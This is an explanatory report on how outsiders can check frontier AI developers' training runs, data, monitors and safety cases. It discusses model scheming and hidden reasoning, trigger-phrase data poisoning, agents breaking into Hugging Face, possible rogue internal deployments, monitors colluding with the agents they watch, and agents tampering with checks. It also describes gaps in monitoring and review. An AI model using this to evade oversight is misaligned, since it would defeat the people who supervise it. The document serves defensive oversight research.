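Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes that outsiders examine the later stages of training as well as the finished model. Apollo worries about a model that schemes too carefully to do anything visibly wrong, and whose reasoning people can't interpret well enough to predict its behavior. Apollo thinks it likely, though it is very uncertain, that an earlier checkpoint would have shown the same aims openly, before further training made them harder to see.

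In a checkpoint evaluation, outside researchers test versions of the model saved during training and read their raw chains of thought, but see no training data. The developer can run a fixed set of tests and return the transcripts, or it can give the researchers API access to the checkpoints. API access is more useful because the researchers can follow up on surprising results, but Apollo thinks developers could start piloting the fixed tests immediately.

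In a data inspection, the outsider examines the fine-tuning datasets, the reinforcement learning tasks and reward models, and the records of the model's attempts. These bear directly on the claim that training gave the model no incentive to subvert oversight. A checkpoint that fakes good behaviour in an evaluation is worrying, but it would be worse if the model had been rewarded for faking it during training. The data may also show whether the cause was one broken dataset or an incentive spread across hundreds of tasks. Apollo expects a developer's own staff to be under pressure to conclude that the problem is easy to fix.

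In a process review, the developer shares a log of what went wrong during training and what it did in response. Suppose the developer notices alarming reasoning from the model, adds examples of nicer reasoning, and resumes training. Suppose it does this twenty times. Each decision may be sensible, but the combined effect could be much like training the model to hide its thoughts. Apollo concedes that nobody yet knows how much of this is acceptable.

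Developers will worry that assessments could expose their secrets. Limiting what leaves their machines can protect training data, as it can weights. But an algorithm may be short enough for an assessor to remember, so developers usually protect algorithms with confidentiality agreements. For a pilot, Apollo suggests using an old training run, or sharing only the training data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently. Apollo doesn't expect the assessments to delay a release, because they can run alongside training.

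### Sending grading prompts to the developer

Apollo also describes a way for an outsider to inspect training data without direct access to it. The outsider writes grading prompts that tell an AI model how to score each training record, for example from 1 to 10 for signs that the model being evaluated was trying to game its training. The developer runs the prompts over the data and returns the scores.

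If the developer returns scores for a million attempts and 2,000 of them are 9 or 10, the outsider can't tell from the scores whether the model was gaming its training in those attempts or had been asked to write grading software. The scoring prompt might also miss cases of gaming, perhaps because the model had developed its own shorthand for the grader.

For this reason, Apollo thinks the outsider will almost certainly need some raw data to adapt the prompts to a particular training run. The developer could limit what it reveals by returning only the top-scoring records, or those on which different grading models disagree most. The top-scoring records would show false alarms, and the disagreements might show some misses. If every grading model missed the shorthand, neither set would reveal it, so the outsider should also ask for a random sample of low-scoring records.

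A secure enclave could authenticate the scores, but it would not show that the developer had loaded all the data.

### Finding 250 documents in a billion

Even an outsider with full access to the training data can't read all of it. Suppose a billion documents include 250 harmful ones, and the outsider reads a million at random. Each harmful document has a 99.9% chance of falling outside the sample, so the chance of missing them all is 0.999²⁵⁰, or about 78%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the outsider would have to read about 12 million documents.

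A few hundred documents can be enough to change a model's behaviour. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included documents with a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. With 250 of these documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the tokens in the largest model's training data.

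Souly and colleagues also tested a more serious harm than gibberish by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger. Again, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not on their share of the data. But further training on clean data weakened another of their backdoors, which made the model switch languages, so 250 poisoned documents may not be enough for every behaviour or for a model that goes through much more training.

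An outsider who knows what to look for can search the whole dataset, which is far more efficient than reading random samples. Shi and colleagues indexed all of OLMo 2's training data so they could look up any 13-token sequence. Banaei and colleagues searched more than eight terabytes for passages of at least 40 words that matched their candidate documents.

If the outsider doesn't know the exact words, a classifier can score every document. Suppose it flags 90% of the harmful documents and 0.01% of the harmless ones. It would flag about 100,000 documents, including 225 of the 250 harmful ones. To have about a 95% chance of finding a harmful document, the outsider would have to read 1,300 of the flagged documents at random, instead of 12 million documents without the classifier. But an attacker could write poisoned documents that look harmless, and the classifier might flag none of those.

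A search that finds no harmful documents is evidence of their absence only for the kinds of harm the search can detect, and only if the developer supplied all the training data.

### Proofs of training

A developer could hand over a clean dataset and train on another. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose that it also give a verifier a transcript of the training run, consisting of the data in order, the code and the checkpoints. The verifier checks whether they fit together:

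1. The developer has to derive the run's random seed from a hash of the dataset and a short random number. The seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, so the developer can't choose either to support a false transcript. The verifier recalculates it.
2. A model usually predicts documents unusually well just after training on them. The verifier samples about 1% of the documents and checks that this effect appears at the right checkpoints.
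3. The verifier looks for unusually large changes in the weights between checkpoints.
4. It repeats suspicious stretches of training and compares the resulting weights with the developer's.

Fixing the starting weights in this way should also block the backdoor described earlier that hides in a network's random first layer.

In experiments on small models, the checks exposed a transcript that spliced two training runs together, and detected when the developer had skipped even 5% of the data in a stretch. Secret additions are harder to detect because the verifier can't check whether a model has memorised documents that the verifier doesn't know about. Repeating a stretch of training revealed additions as small as 5%, but the results differ slightly even when the developer has added nothing, because of how hardware rounds numbers. A small enough addition could be indistinguishable from that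 normal variation. Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet detect inserted backdoors, so an outsider shouldn't expect it to reveal 250 extra documents.

The method also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because the seed depends on data that doesn't exist when the run starts. It therefore can't check much of the training in which a model could earn rewards for subverting oversight. The verifier must have access to the data and the weights. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could disclose only hashes and supply the full files on an isolated cluster that both sides trust.

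If training gave exactly the same numbers every time, a verifier who repeated the right step could detect even one extra document. *Verde* (2025) describes software that makes training results identical across different hardware. Several trainers run the same program, and if their results differ, a referee narrows the dispute to one training step and then to one operation. *OPEN-1B* (2026) reports a complete pretraining run for which the developers released the data and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Anyone can repeat any step exactly on a consumer graphics card or an ordinary processor.

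Repeating every step would take as much computation as the original training, so a verifier has to choose which parts to repeat. *ReplayAudit* (2026), which deals with outsourced fine-tuning, chooses intervals using sealed records of the loss and the size of each update. In tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this cut the median audit time by 49% and 67% when the trainer had changed the learning rate, but made the audit 38% slower when the trainer had skipped updates in places that the records didn't mark as suspicious.

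Zero-knowledge proofs, discussed earlier for test results, could let an outsider check training without seeing the weights or the data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies them to fine-tuning that trains only a small number of parameters. Proving takes about 17 seconds per step, so 10,000 steps would take about 47 hours, but a laptop can check the final proof in less than a fifth of a second. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates proving times for models with up to 13 billion parameters by timing individual operations and adding them up, not by proving a complete training run.

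| Method | Scale | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript checks (Choi and colleagues) | Models with up to 1 billion parameters | About 1.3% of the training computation, plus any retraining |
| Several trainers and a referee (*Verde*) | A Llama model with 1 billion parameters | About 60% overhead for exact reproducibility, and at least two full runs |
| Exact replay of any step (*OPEN-1B*) | One complete pretraining run | Core matrix operations several times slower |
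| Selective replay (*ReplayAudit*) | Prototype with 7 billion parameters | Depends on which intervals the verifier repeats |
| Zero-knowledge proof of fine-tuning (*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*) | Light fine-tuning only | About 17 seconds per step |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training (*zkLLMPoT*) | Estimates for 0.125 to 13 billion parameters | Added up from separate operations |

All of these are far smaller than the training of a frontier model with a trillion parameters.

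### What else the developer may have done

A valid proof that a developer trained a model on the declared data doesn't show that the developer did nothing else to the model. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) points out that a developer could train on a private dataset first and then on the declared one. A proof of fine-tuning has the same gap, because the existing model may already contain a backdoor. The developer could also train the model further after the training covered by the proof, or edit its weights directly.

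To rule out training on undeclared data, a proof of training would have to start from random weights that the developer couldn't choose, cover every update including reinforcement learning, and end with a hash of the final weights. The outsider would then need evidence that the deployed model has the same hash. With this complete record, confirming that particular data wasn't used in training would only require searching the declared data.

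An outsider with log-probabilities from an API could partly check whether a deployed model came from a particular training run. Models tend to remember recent training data better than older data, so a model from that run should tend to assign higher probabilities to examples that came later in it. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models for this pattern. In all but six, it was so strong that chance would produce it at most about once in 100 million tries.

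Kuditipudi and colleagues designed the test for a developer who suspects someone else of using its model, so they assume the developer reports its training order honestly. A dishonest developer could sort its declared data by the deployed model's probabilities and present the result as the training order. Publishing a hash of the order before training would prevent this. Even then, a match would show only that the deployed model descends from the declared run, because the test is designed to work on models that have had further training.

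A complete record of one run would also leave out the runs that the developer abandoned. If the developer trained twelve versions and released the one that looked best in safety tests, that version's record could be fully accurate and still not mention the other eleven. An outsider would need a process review to learn about them.

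## Checking claims about monitoring

A developer that can't show exactly what training taught its model can argue instead that it would notice if the model misbehaved. Two of the four claims in Apollo Research's list, the deployment claim and the detection claim, depend on this argument. The evidence for both comes largely from offline monitoring, in which monitors read records of what an agent has already done and people review what the monitors flag. Offline monitoring can limit the damage from a harmful action but can't prevent the action.

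### The parts of a monitoring claim

In November 2026, monika_j and Hobbhahn proposed six claims that a developer should be able to make about its monitors. All six concern detection, and they leave aside containment measures such as sandboxes. The list begins with three claims that any argument from monitoring needs:

- Coverage: monitors run in every setting where the company uses its models internally.
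- Capability: the monitors would detect a rogue internal deployment, meaning AI agents running inside the company outside its control.
- Trust: the developer has good reason to trust the monitors themselves.

Monitoring helps only if someone acts on what it flags, so *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that outsiders also check how flags are escalated and reviewed. monika_j and Hobbhahn also ask whether the developer would disclose an incident appropriately. Outsiders need different access to check each of these.

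| Part | API to the monitor | Remote execution on stored logs | On-site review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | No help | Shows which logged sessions a monitor read | Needed to find activity that left no log |
| Capability | Enough to measure detection of the outsider's own test cases | Needed to count flags on real work | Needed to judge which flags are false and whether the test cases are realistic |
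| Trust | Can reveal favouritism | Allows comparison with a second monitor | Needed to learn how the developer built the monitor and who can change it |
| Escalation and review | No help | Can follow flags through the filters and measure delays | Needed to test the human reviewers |
| Disclosure | No help | Little help | Needed to compare internal incident records with public reports |

### Coverage

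Running the strongest monitor on everything takes a lot of compute, so developers often run lighter monitors widely and save the better ones for riskier work. This leaves a gap if the rules for assigning monitors give some risky work a weak monitor or none.

Monitoring can have gaps even when the reported coverage is high. OpenAI reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of traffic. But according to Charnock and colleagues, its chain-of-thought monitors did not run on the cybersecurity tests from which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring requirements to more kinds of training and testing. METR found that Anthropic's internal monitoring covered only work done through Claude Code, the company's coding tool, and missed agents' calls to subagents.

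An API to the monitor can't reveal gaps in the monitor's coverage, because it shows only how the monitor judges the transcripts it receives. With remote execution, an outsider could count how many stored sessions have a monitor's verdict attached, but the logs can be incomplete too. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident, they estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts, because containers had reset or runs had ended early. A program that checked every stored transcript would still have missed that activity.

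Someone on site can test coverage directly by starting harmless sessions in each setting and checking that the monitor returns a verdict on them. If it does so for all of 60 randomly chosen sessions, the unmonitored share is at most about 5%, with 95% confidence (the rule of three). Each setting needs its own sample, because agents with access to the weights might account for one session in 10,000, and a sample of all sessions would almost certainly include none of theirs.

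### Recall

Recall is the share of harmful cases that a monitor flags. An outsider could measure it by writing 200 transcripts in which an agent does something harmful and sending them to the monitor through an API. If the monitor flags 190, its recall is 95%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 91% to 98%. If the monitor covers only 80% of agent activity, overall detection is about 0.80 × 0.95, or 76%.

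This calculation assumes that harmful acts are spread evenly across monitored and unmonitored work. If half of them happened in the unmonitored fifth of the work, detection would fall to 47.5%. Repeated attempts don't necessarily make detection much more likely. If each of three attempts had an independent 76% chance of being detected, the developer would have a 98.6% chance of noticing at least one. But if an agent always works in the same setting, and that setting has a one in five chance of being unmonitored, the developer's chance of ever noticing can't exceed 80%.

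The confidence interval also accounts only for chance variation in a sample of 200, and the choice of test cases can matter more. Before deployment there are usually no real attacks to test on, so developers use synthetic ones. In AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers had generated them. With 80% coverage, overall detection would be between 62% and 80%. AISI calls it an unsolved problem to show that synthetic attacks represent the harmful activity in deployment.

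If outsiders supply their own test cases, the developer at least can't choose ones that make its monitor look good. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside teams have already stress-tested monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI.

Another way to estimate misses is to have people read a sample of the real transcripts that the monitor didn't flag, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends. If the sample overrepresents some kinds of transcript, the results have to be weighted to match the real proportions. Suppose a company has a million unflagged transcripts, 50,000 of them from agents with access to sensitive systems. An outsider reads 500 of these and 500 of the rest, and finds five harmful acts in the first group and none in the second. The unweighted rate of five in 1,000 would suggest 5,000 misses in the million, but the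 weighted estimate is 1% of 50,000, or 500.

Even the weighted estimate is uncertain. By the rule of three, finding nothing in 500 routine transcripts still allows a miss rate of up to 0.6%, which would mean as many as 5,700 more harmful acts. Reading transcripts at random also seldom turns up very rare failures, so planted cases are the only practical test for those.

### False alarms and human reviewers

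A monitor could reach 100% recall by flagging everything, so recall means little without the false-alarm rate. An outsider can't measure that rate well with invented transcripts, because it depends on what the developer's agents ordinarily do. With remote execution, the developer's server could run the monitor over real logs and return the number of flags. Somebody would still have to read some of the flagged transcripts to estimate how many were false alarms.

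False alarms matter because reviewers may not have time to read every flag. Suppose a company's agents produce a million transcripts a week, and ten contain an attempt at subversion. A monitor with 80% coverage and 95% recall flags 7.6 of the ten on average. If it also flags 0.1% of the innocent transcripts it checks, it adds about 800 false alarms. Reviewers who read 50 flags a week, chosen at random, will see about 6% of the flagged attempts on average. That is less than 5% of all the attempts, although the monitor detects 76% of them.

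Developers filter the transcripts their monitors flag before people review them. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from Anthropic's published figures that its monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people review about 50. The monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, so they must check 50 to 100 million a week, and people read at most about one in a million. These figures cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

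One flag in 2,000 reaches a person, so a poor filter could discard the real problems that an excellent monitor flags. Anthropic says it has not extensively evaluated the summarisation and human-review stages, and that it sometimes updates filters without checking the effect on recall.

Review also takes time. Pistillo and colleagues divide the delay into the time from the agent's action to the flag, from the flag to a person's review, and from the review to a remedy. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, the monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours. A sudden increase in flags could make the delay much longer. At 50 transcripts a week, reading 5,000 would take almost two years, though reviewers could presumably work faster in an emergency.

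An outsider could calculate these delays from timestamps in the logs, but testing the reviewers requires the company's cooperation. Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting flaws in agent activity and counting how many get past both the monitors and the reviewers. Other fields run similar tests. The US Transportation Security Administration inserts images of fake weapons into airport screeners' X-ray feeds, and clinical laboratories must test samples whose results the regulator already knows. As of November 2026, nobody had published a comparable test of the people who review AI monitors' flags.

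Such a test would be slow at the current rate of review. If one in ten of the 50 transcripts reviewed each week were planted, it would take 40 weeks to show reviewers 200 of them. Reviewers would see only 20 in a month, and even if they caught them all, their true miss rate could still be as high as about 14%. The result might also be too favourable, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

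### What outsiders would need to see

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concludes that outsiders can't judge how effective this monitoring is overall from the information that Anthropic and OpenAI have released. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how many of those attacks reach a human reviewer after filtering. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently, which is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious cases.

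GovAI recommends that companies:

1. report the share of model outputs that they monitor, for each type of deployment;
2. report the share of synthetic attacks that the system sends to human review;
3. report the share of those that reviewers escalate;
4. report the time between an attack and its detection;
5. make the synthetic attacks resemble the ones a misaligned model might really attempt.

Together, the first three figures describe the whole system much better than the monitor's recall does. Suppose the monitor flags 190 of 200 synthetic attacks, a recall of 95%. Later filters discard 20 of those, and reviewers escalate 153 of the remaining 170. If the company monitors 80% of its agents' output, the overall detection rate is 0.80 × 153/200, or about 61%. A company that published only the 95% would leave out the attacks missed because of filtering, reviewer error and unmonitored output.

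A developer could publish all of these figures without revealing any weights or transcripts. An outsider could check the second and third by inserting their own attacks and following them to the end. Checking the fifth recommendation requires judgement, because the outsider would have to read synthetic attacks alongside real transcripts and decide whether a reviewer or a monitor could tell them apart.

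### Trust in the monitor

Developers often build monitors from their own internal models, so a monitor may be closely related to the agent it watches. Pistillo and colleagues warn that such a monitor may share the agent's blind spots or collude with it. For example, if the same flawed training led both models to treat deleting a failing test as a normal way to finish a task, the monitor might fail to flag the deletion even when given a full account of it.

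An outsider with API access could test whether a monitor favours copies of its own model by sending it pairs of transcripts that describe the same harmful actions but attribute them to different models. If the monitor flags 180 of 200 transcripts when they are attributed to another company's model, but 150 of 200 when they are attributed to a copy of its own, chance is a very unlikely explanation. Equal rates would be weaker evidence against favouritism, because the monitor might ignore the label and recognise its own model by its writing style.

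This method can't expose a shared blind spot, because the monitor would pass both transcripts in a pair. To look for one, the outsider could use remote execution to run a second monitor, built from an unrelated model, over the same logs and read the cases where the two monitors disagree. An embedded assessor could also learn which model is the monitor, what the developer trained it on, and who can change its instructions or switch it off.

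### Tests of monitorability

A monitor's recall on one agent may not carry over to the next, because some models are harder to monitor than others. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines an AI system's monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what it is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. If monitorability falls from one model to the next, outsiders have reason not to rely on recall figures from the earlier model.

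OpenAI's proposal for measuring this comes from Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*. They point out that the result depends on the monitor as well as the agent. If an agent describes its plans openly in French and the monitor can't read French, that monitor can't detect the plans. They use three kinds of test:

- In an intervention test, the researchers change something in the prompt, such as adding a hint to a multiple-choice question. If this changes the agent's answers, the monitor has to find evidence that the hint was the reason. The researchers tell the monitor that there was a hint even when there wasn't, so that its instructions are the same in both conditions.
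- In a process test, the agent solves a problem that has only a few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires one of a few known theorems. If the answer is right, the monitor has to find signs that the agent used one of them.
- In an outcome-property test, the result itself reveals what the agent did. For example, if the agent passes every check on an impossible coding task, it must have tampered with the checks, and the monitor has to find evidence of this.

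Guan and colleagues score a monitor by multiplying its true positive rate (recall) by its true negative rate, the share of innocent cases it correctly passes. They call the product g-mean². A monitor that guesses at random scores 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, and one that flags everything scores zero. Unlike accuracy, the score doesn't change just because one agent misbehaves more often than another, so it allows fair comparisons between models.

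A monitor's recall minus its false-alarm rate is less useful for planning human review than the two rates given separately. A monitor with 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate scores 0.94, and so does one with 99% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate. On a million innocent transcripts, the first would raise 10,000 false alarms and the second 50,000. A safety case should therefore state both rates.

Guan and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor and found most frontier models fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable. A monitor that read only the chain of thought did much better than one that read only the actions and final answers, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. A developer could sometimes replace a model with a smaller one that reasons for longer, which would be as capable and easier to monitor but would use more computation. Reinforcement learning had not materially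 reduced monitorability at the scale they studied, though GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought has since been harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Each kind of test has a weakness. Suppose an agent chooses answer B in 20% of runs without a hint and in 50% with one. The hint caused at least three in five of the B answers in the second group, but researchers can't tell which ones, so they can't say whether the monitor judged a particular run correctly. A process test counts against the monitor if the agent finds a valid solution that the test's designers didn't think of. If an agent honestly completes a task that the designers believed impossible, an outcome-property test marks the monitor wrong for correctly finding no cheating.

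Many of the tests also involve no misbehaviour. Guan and colleagues hope that these neutral tests still indicate how well a monitor would detect misbehaviour, and their correlations give this some support. But an agent that readily mentions a hint might be less open about sabotage, so the outcome-property tests that involve real misconduct are the most relevant to a safety case.

METR took a more direct approach in January 2026 with a prototype called SHUSHCAST. It gave agents one of six main tasks, such as looking up an election result on Wikipedia, and one of nine side tasks to complete without attracting attention. Some side tasks were harmless, such as copying a line of text into a file, and others were not, such as installing software with a known security flaw. METR described only the main task to the monitor, which read the transcript and estimated the probability that the run was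 suspicious. METR set the threshold so that the monitor flagged 5% of innocent runs.

Among runs in which GPT-5 completed the side task, monitors caught an average of 52% when they couldn't see its reasoning and 80% when they could. Seeing the reasoning made less difference with Claude Sonnet 4.5, perhaps because METR had only summaries of it, or because monitors already caught that model very often. More capable monitors caught more runs, while more capable agents were caught less often. When the reasoning was hidden, the gap in ability between agent and monitor helped predict whether the monitor caught the agent. A developer that upgrades its agents but keeps the old monitor should therefore expect to catch a smaller share of side tasks.

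METR calls the work early-stage. The task set was small, and METR hadn't trained the agents for secrecy or worked hard to get the best performance from the monitors. It is still unclear how well results like these, or Guan and colleagues' scores, predict whether monitors would detect real sabotage. In December 2026, AISI still described the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

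The 5% false-alarm rate also makes METR's figures hard to use in a safety case. At 50 million transcripts a week, it would produce 2.5 million false alarms, about 25 times the total number of flags Anthropic's monitors raise. A production monitor has to use a stricter threshold, at which it will catch fewer harmful runs. An outsider should therefore ask for recall at the threshold the developer uses in production.

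## Outside reviews of real safety cases

Developers decide whether outsiders see figures such as a monitor's recall at the threshold it uses in production. Outsiders have reviewed several real safety cases and risk reports, with very different amounts of help from the developers. One team worked almost entirely from published documents. METR has read confidential reports and interviewed staff, and in 2026 a few evaluators began working inside the companies.

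### A review from published documents

In a safety case published in 2025, Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) describe in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* how six people reviewed it over three months, each working about one day a week. Google DeepMind clarified the main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft near the end. None of the steps described in the paper involved running the model.

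Google DeepMind's argument has two parts:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned AI would need the stealth of the most skilled humans and also some situational awareness, meaning an understanding of what it is and what circumstances it is in.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these, judging by its results on tasks that stand in for the real abilities.

The team used Assurance 2.0, a method from safety engineering in which reviewers look for defeaters, doubts that would break a step of the argument if justified. Each member first read the case alone and noted concerns. The team then checked the scope and logic, made its own list of ways the model could cause harm, and developed three counter-arguments. Two members each took one part of the argument, then criticised each other's work. The team also tried to weigh the evidence using confirmation theory, which studies how far evidence supports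 a claim, but the outputs weren't directly useful.

In the most damaging finding, Barrett and colleagues argue that a misaligned AI might not need stealth to cause serious harm. It might only need to get one bad change past the ordinary controls on a powerful system, as happened in two incidents where nobody had to hide anything. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and it lost over $460 million.

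Knight Capital is the weaker example because its loss falls below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, which is losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. Both cases were also accidents, and Google DeepMind could reply that saboteurs, unlike people who make mistakes, have to conceal their intentions. But a saboteur can disguise a harmful change as a mistake and choose the change that would do the most damage.

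If a model can cause severe harm with less than top human-level stealth, showing that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks that level of stealth isn't enough. The case would have to rely on the model's lack of situational awareness, and the reviewers found that support weak too. The works that Google DeepMind cites show at most that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety. They don't establish a level below which a model can't cause severe harm. These flaws in the argument don't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous.

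The reviewers also checked whether the evidence matched its description. Google DeepMind cites "threat modelling and examples" as support for one premise, that humans under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. Barrett and colleagues found no formal threat modelling or worked examples in the paper, only a short paragraph asserting that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees.

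The team couldn't work out exactly what the case covered. Google DeepMind hadn't defined severe harm, so the reviewers had to define it themselves. They couldn't tell whether "the model" included the tools, memory and guardrails around it, or whether "internal deployment" meant use by one company division or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They had no hazard analysis or other engineering records, and they didn't know whether the case had influenced the decision to deploy Gemini. They also wanted to know what would make the case expire, because developers are trying to build some of the abilities that would undermine it. Google DeepMind could have answered most of these questions in a few pages without revealing anything about the weights.

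### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has had access to more information. Since October 2025 it has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues, much as in a safety case, that the risks from its models are acceptably low. For the first review, of a pilot report on sabotage by AI, Anthropic gave METR existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees.

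In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and found its evidence generally clear. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic showed the reviewers five passages it had cut from the public version and a draft of an internal review, and answered more than two dozen of their questions. A reviewer who has read both versions can tell the public whether the cuts change the argument, which nobody can judge from the public version alone.

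The next review was much more critical. Anthropic had argued in a report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development, partly on the basis of a staff survey. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim. It objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and noticed that Anthropic's summary had counted a missing answer as a no. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

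The sample size matters more than the miscount. If none of 20 randomly chosen researchers thinks a model could do their job, up to about 14% of all researchers at the company could still think so, with 95% confidence. If one of the 20 didn't answer, that limit rises only to about 15%. Neither figure accounts for the possibility that researchers judge this poorly, which METR says its earlier research gives reason to suspect.

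METR nevertheless accepted Anthropic's conclusion, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It relied instead on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. The lack of reports is weak evidence, since a company could keep such automation secret. The tests are stronger evidence, and they required access to the model but not to confidential information about Anthropic. METR published its original review beside an updated one that anticipates Anthropic's corrections, and it recommends reading the original.

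### Four companies' internal models

The same month, METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public details METR could publish.

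The main conclusion of METR's *Progress Report* (2026) is that agents in use at the four companies could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, and plausibly had a motive to. This conclusion is about models in use inside the companies, which outsiders with a public API can't test. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically rather than tied to product releases, so it can cover models that a company uses for months before releasing them, or never releases.

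### How fast Anthropic's research is accelerating

In its November assessment, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

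METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. On its main measure, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

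AP (2026) reasonably reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. However, the estimate is about benchmark scores, and METR considers their link to broader abilities uncertain.

Readers can't check much of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report begins with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

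According to Bot Mutiny, METR was also going to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic withdrew this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR disclosed the change, so readers at least know that nobody outside the company has verified the division.

On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report and draws on the same access. METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This disagreement could be important even though both sides think the immediate danger was small, because an early warning threshold is useful only if the company notices when a model crosses it.

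METR took a lot on trust in these reviews. It could compare documents with one another and with what staff told it, which would expose careless errors and some lies. But the company supplied the data, so a consistent set of false records might have gone undetected. METR has also had to rely on companies' own statements about fixes. After METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, OpenAI said it had patched those that affected production, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR hasn't verified this.

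None of the reviewers needed any model's weights for their main findings, and several findings didn't require running a model.

| Finding | What the reviewers needed |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind hadn't established that severe harm requires top human-level stealth | The published case and public accounts of two accidents |
| Anthropic's survey summary counted a missing answer as a no | The survey results |
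| Opus 4.6 was probably unable to automate research in key fields | Tests of the model, and public reports |
| Agents at four companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment | Internal models with raw reasoning, and information about their use and monitoring |
| Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before | Internal data and about 15 interviews |

### Evaluators inside the companies

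A reviewer who relies on documents from a company may never learn that the most important one exists. Embedded assessors are more likely to hear about it, and they can start work long before a model is finished. Apollo Research argues that tests of a final checkpoint couldn't have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face break-in, because they arose much earlier in development.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on 12 September. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR's team had started to get this access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR,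 the interpretability company Goodfire, and Transluce, a nonprofit lab that studies the behaviour of AI models.

| Assessor | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models | Internal tools, company equipment and workspace | No veto by Anthropic, which can require some redactions |
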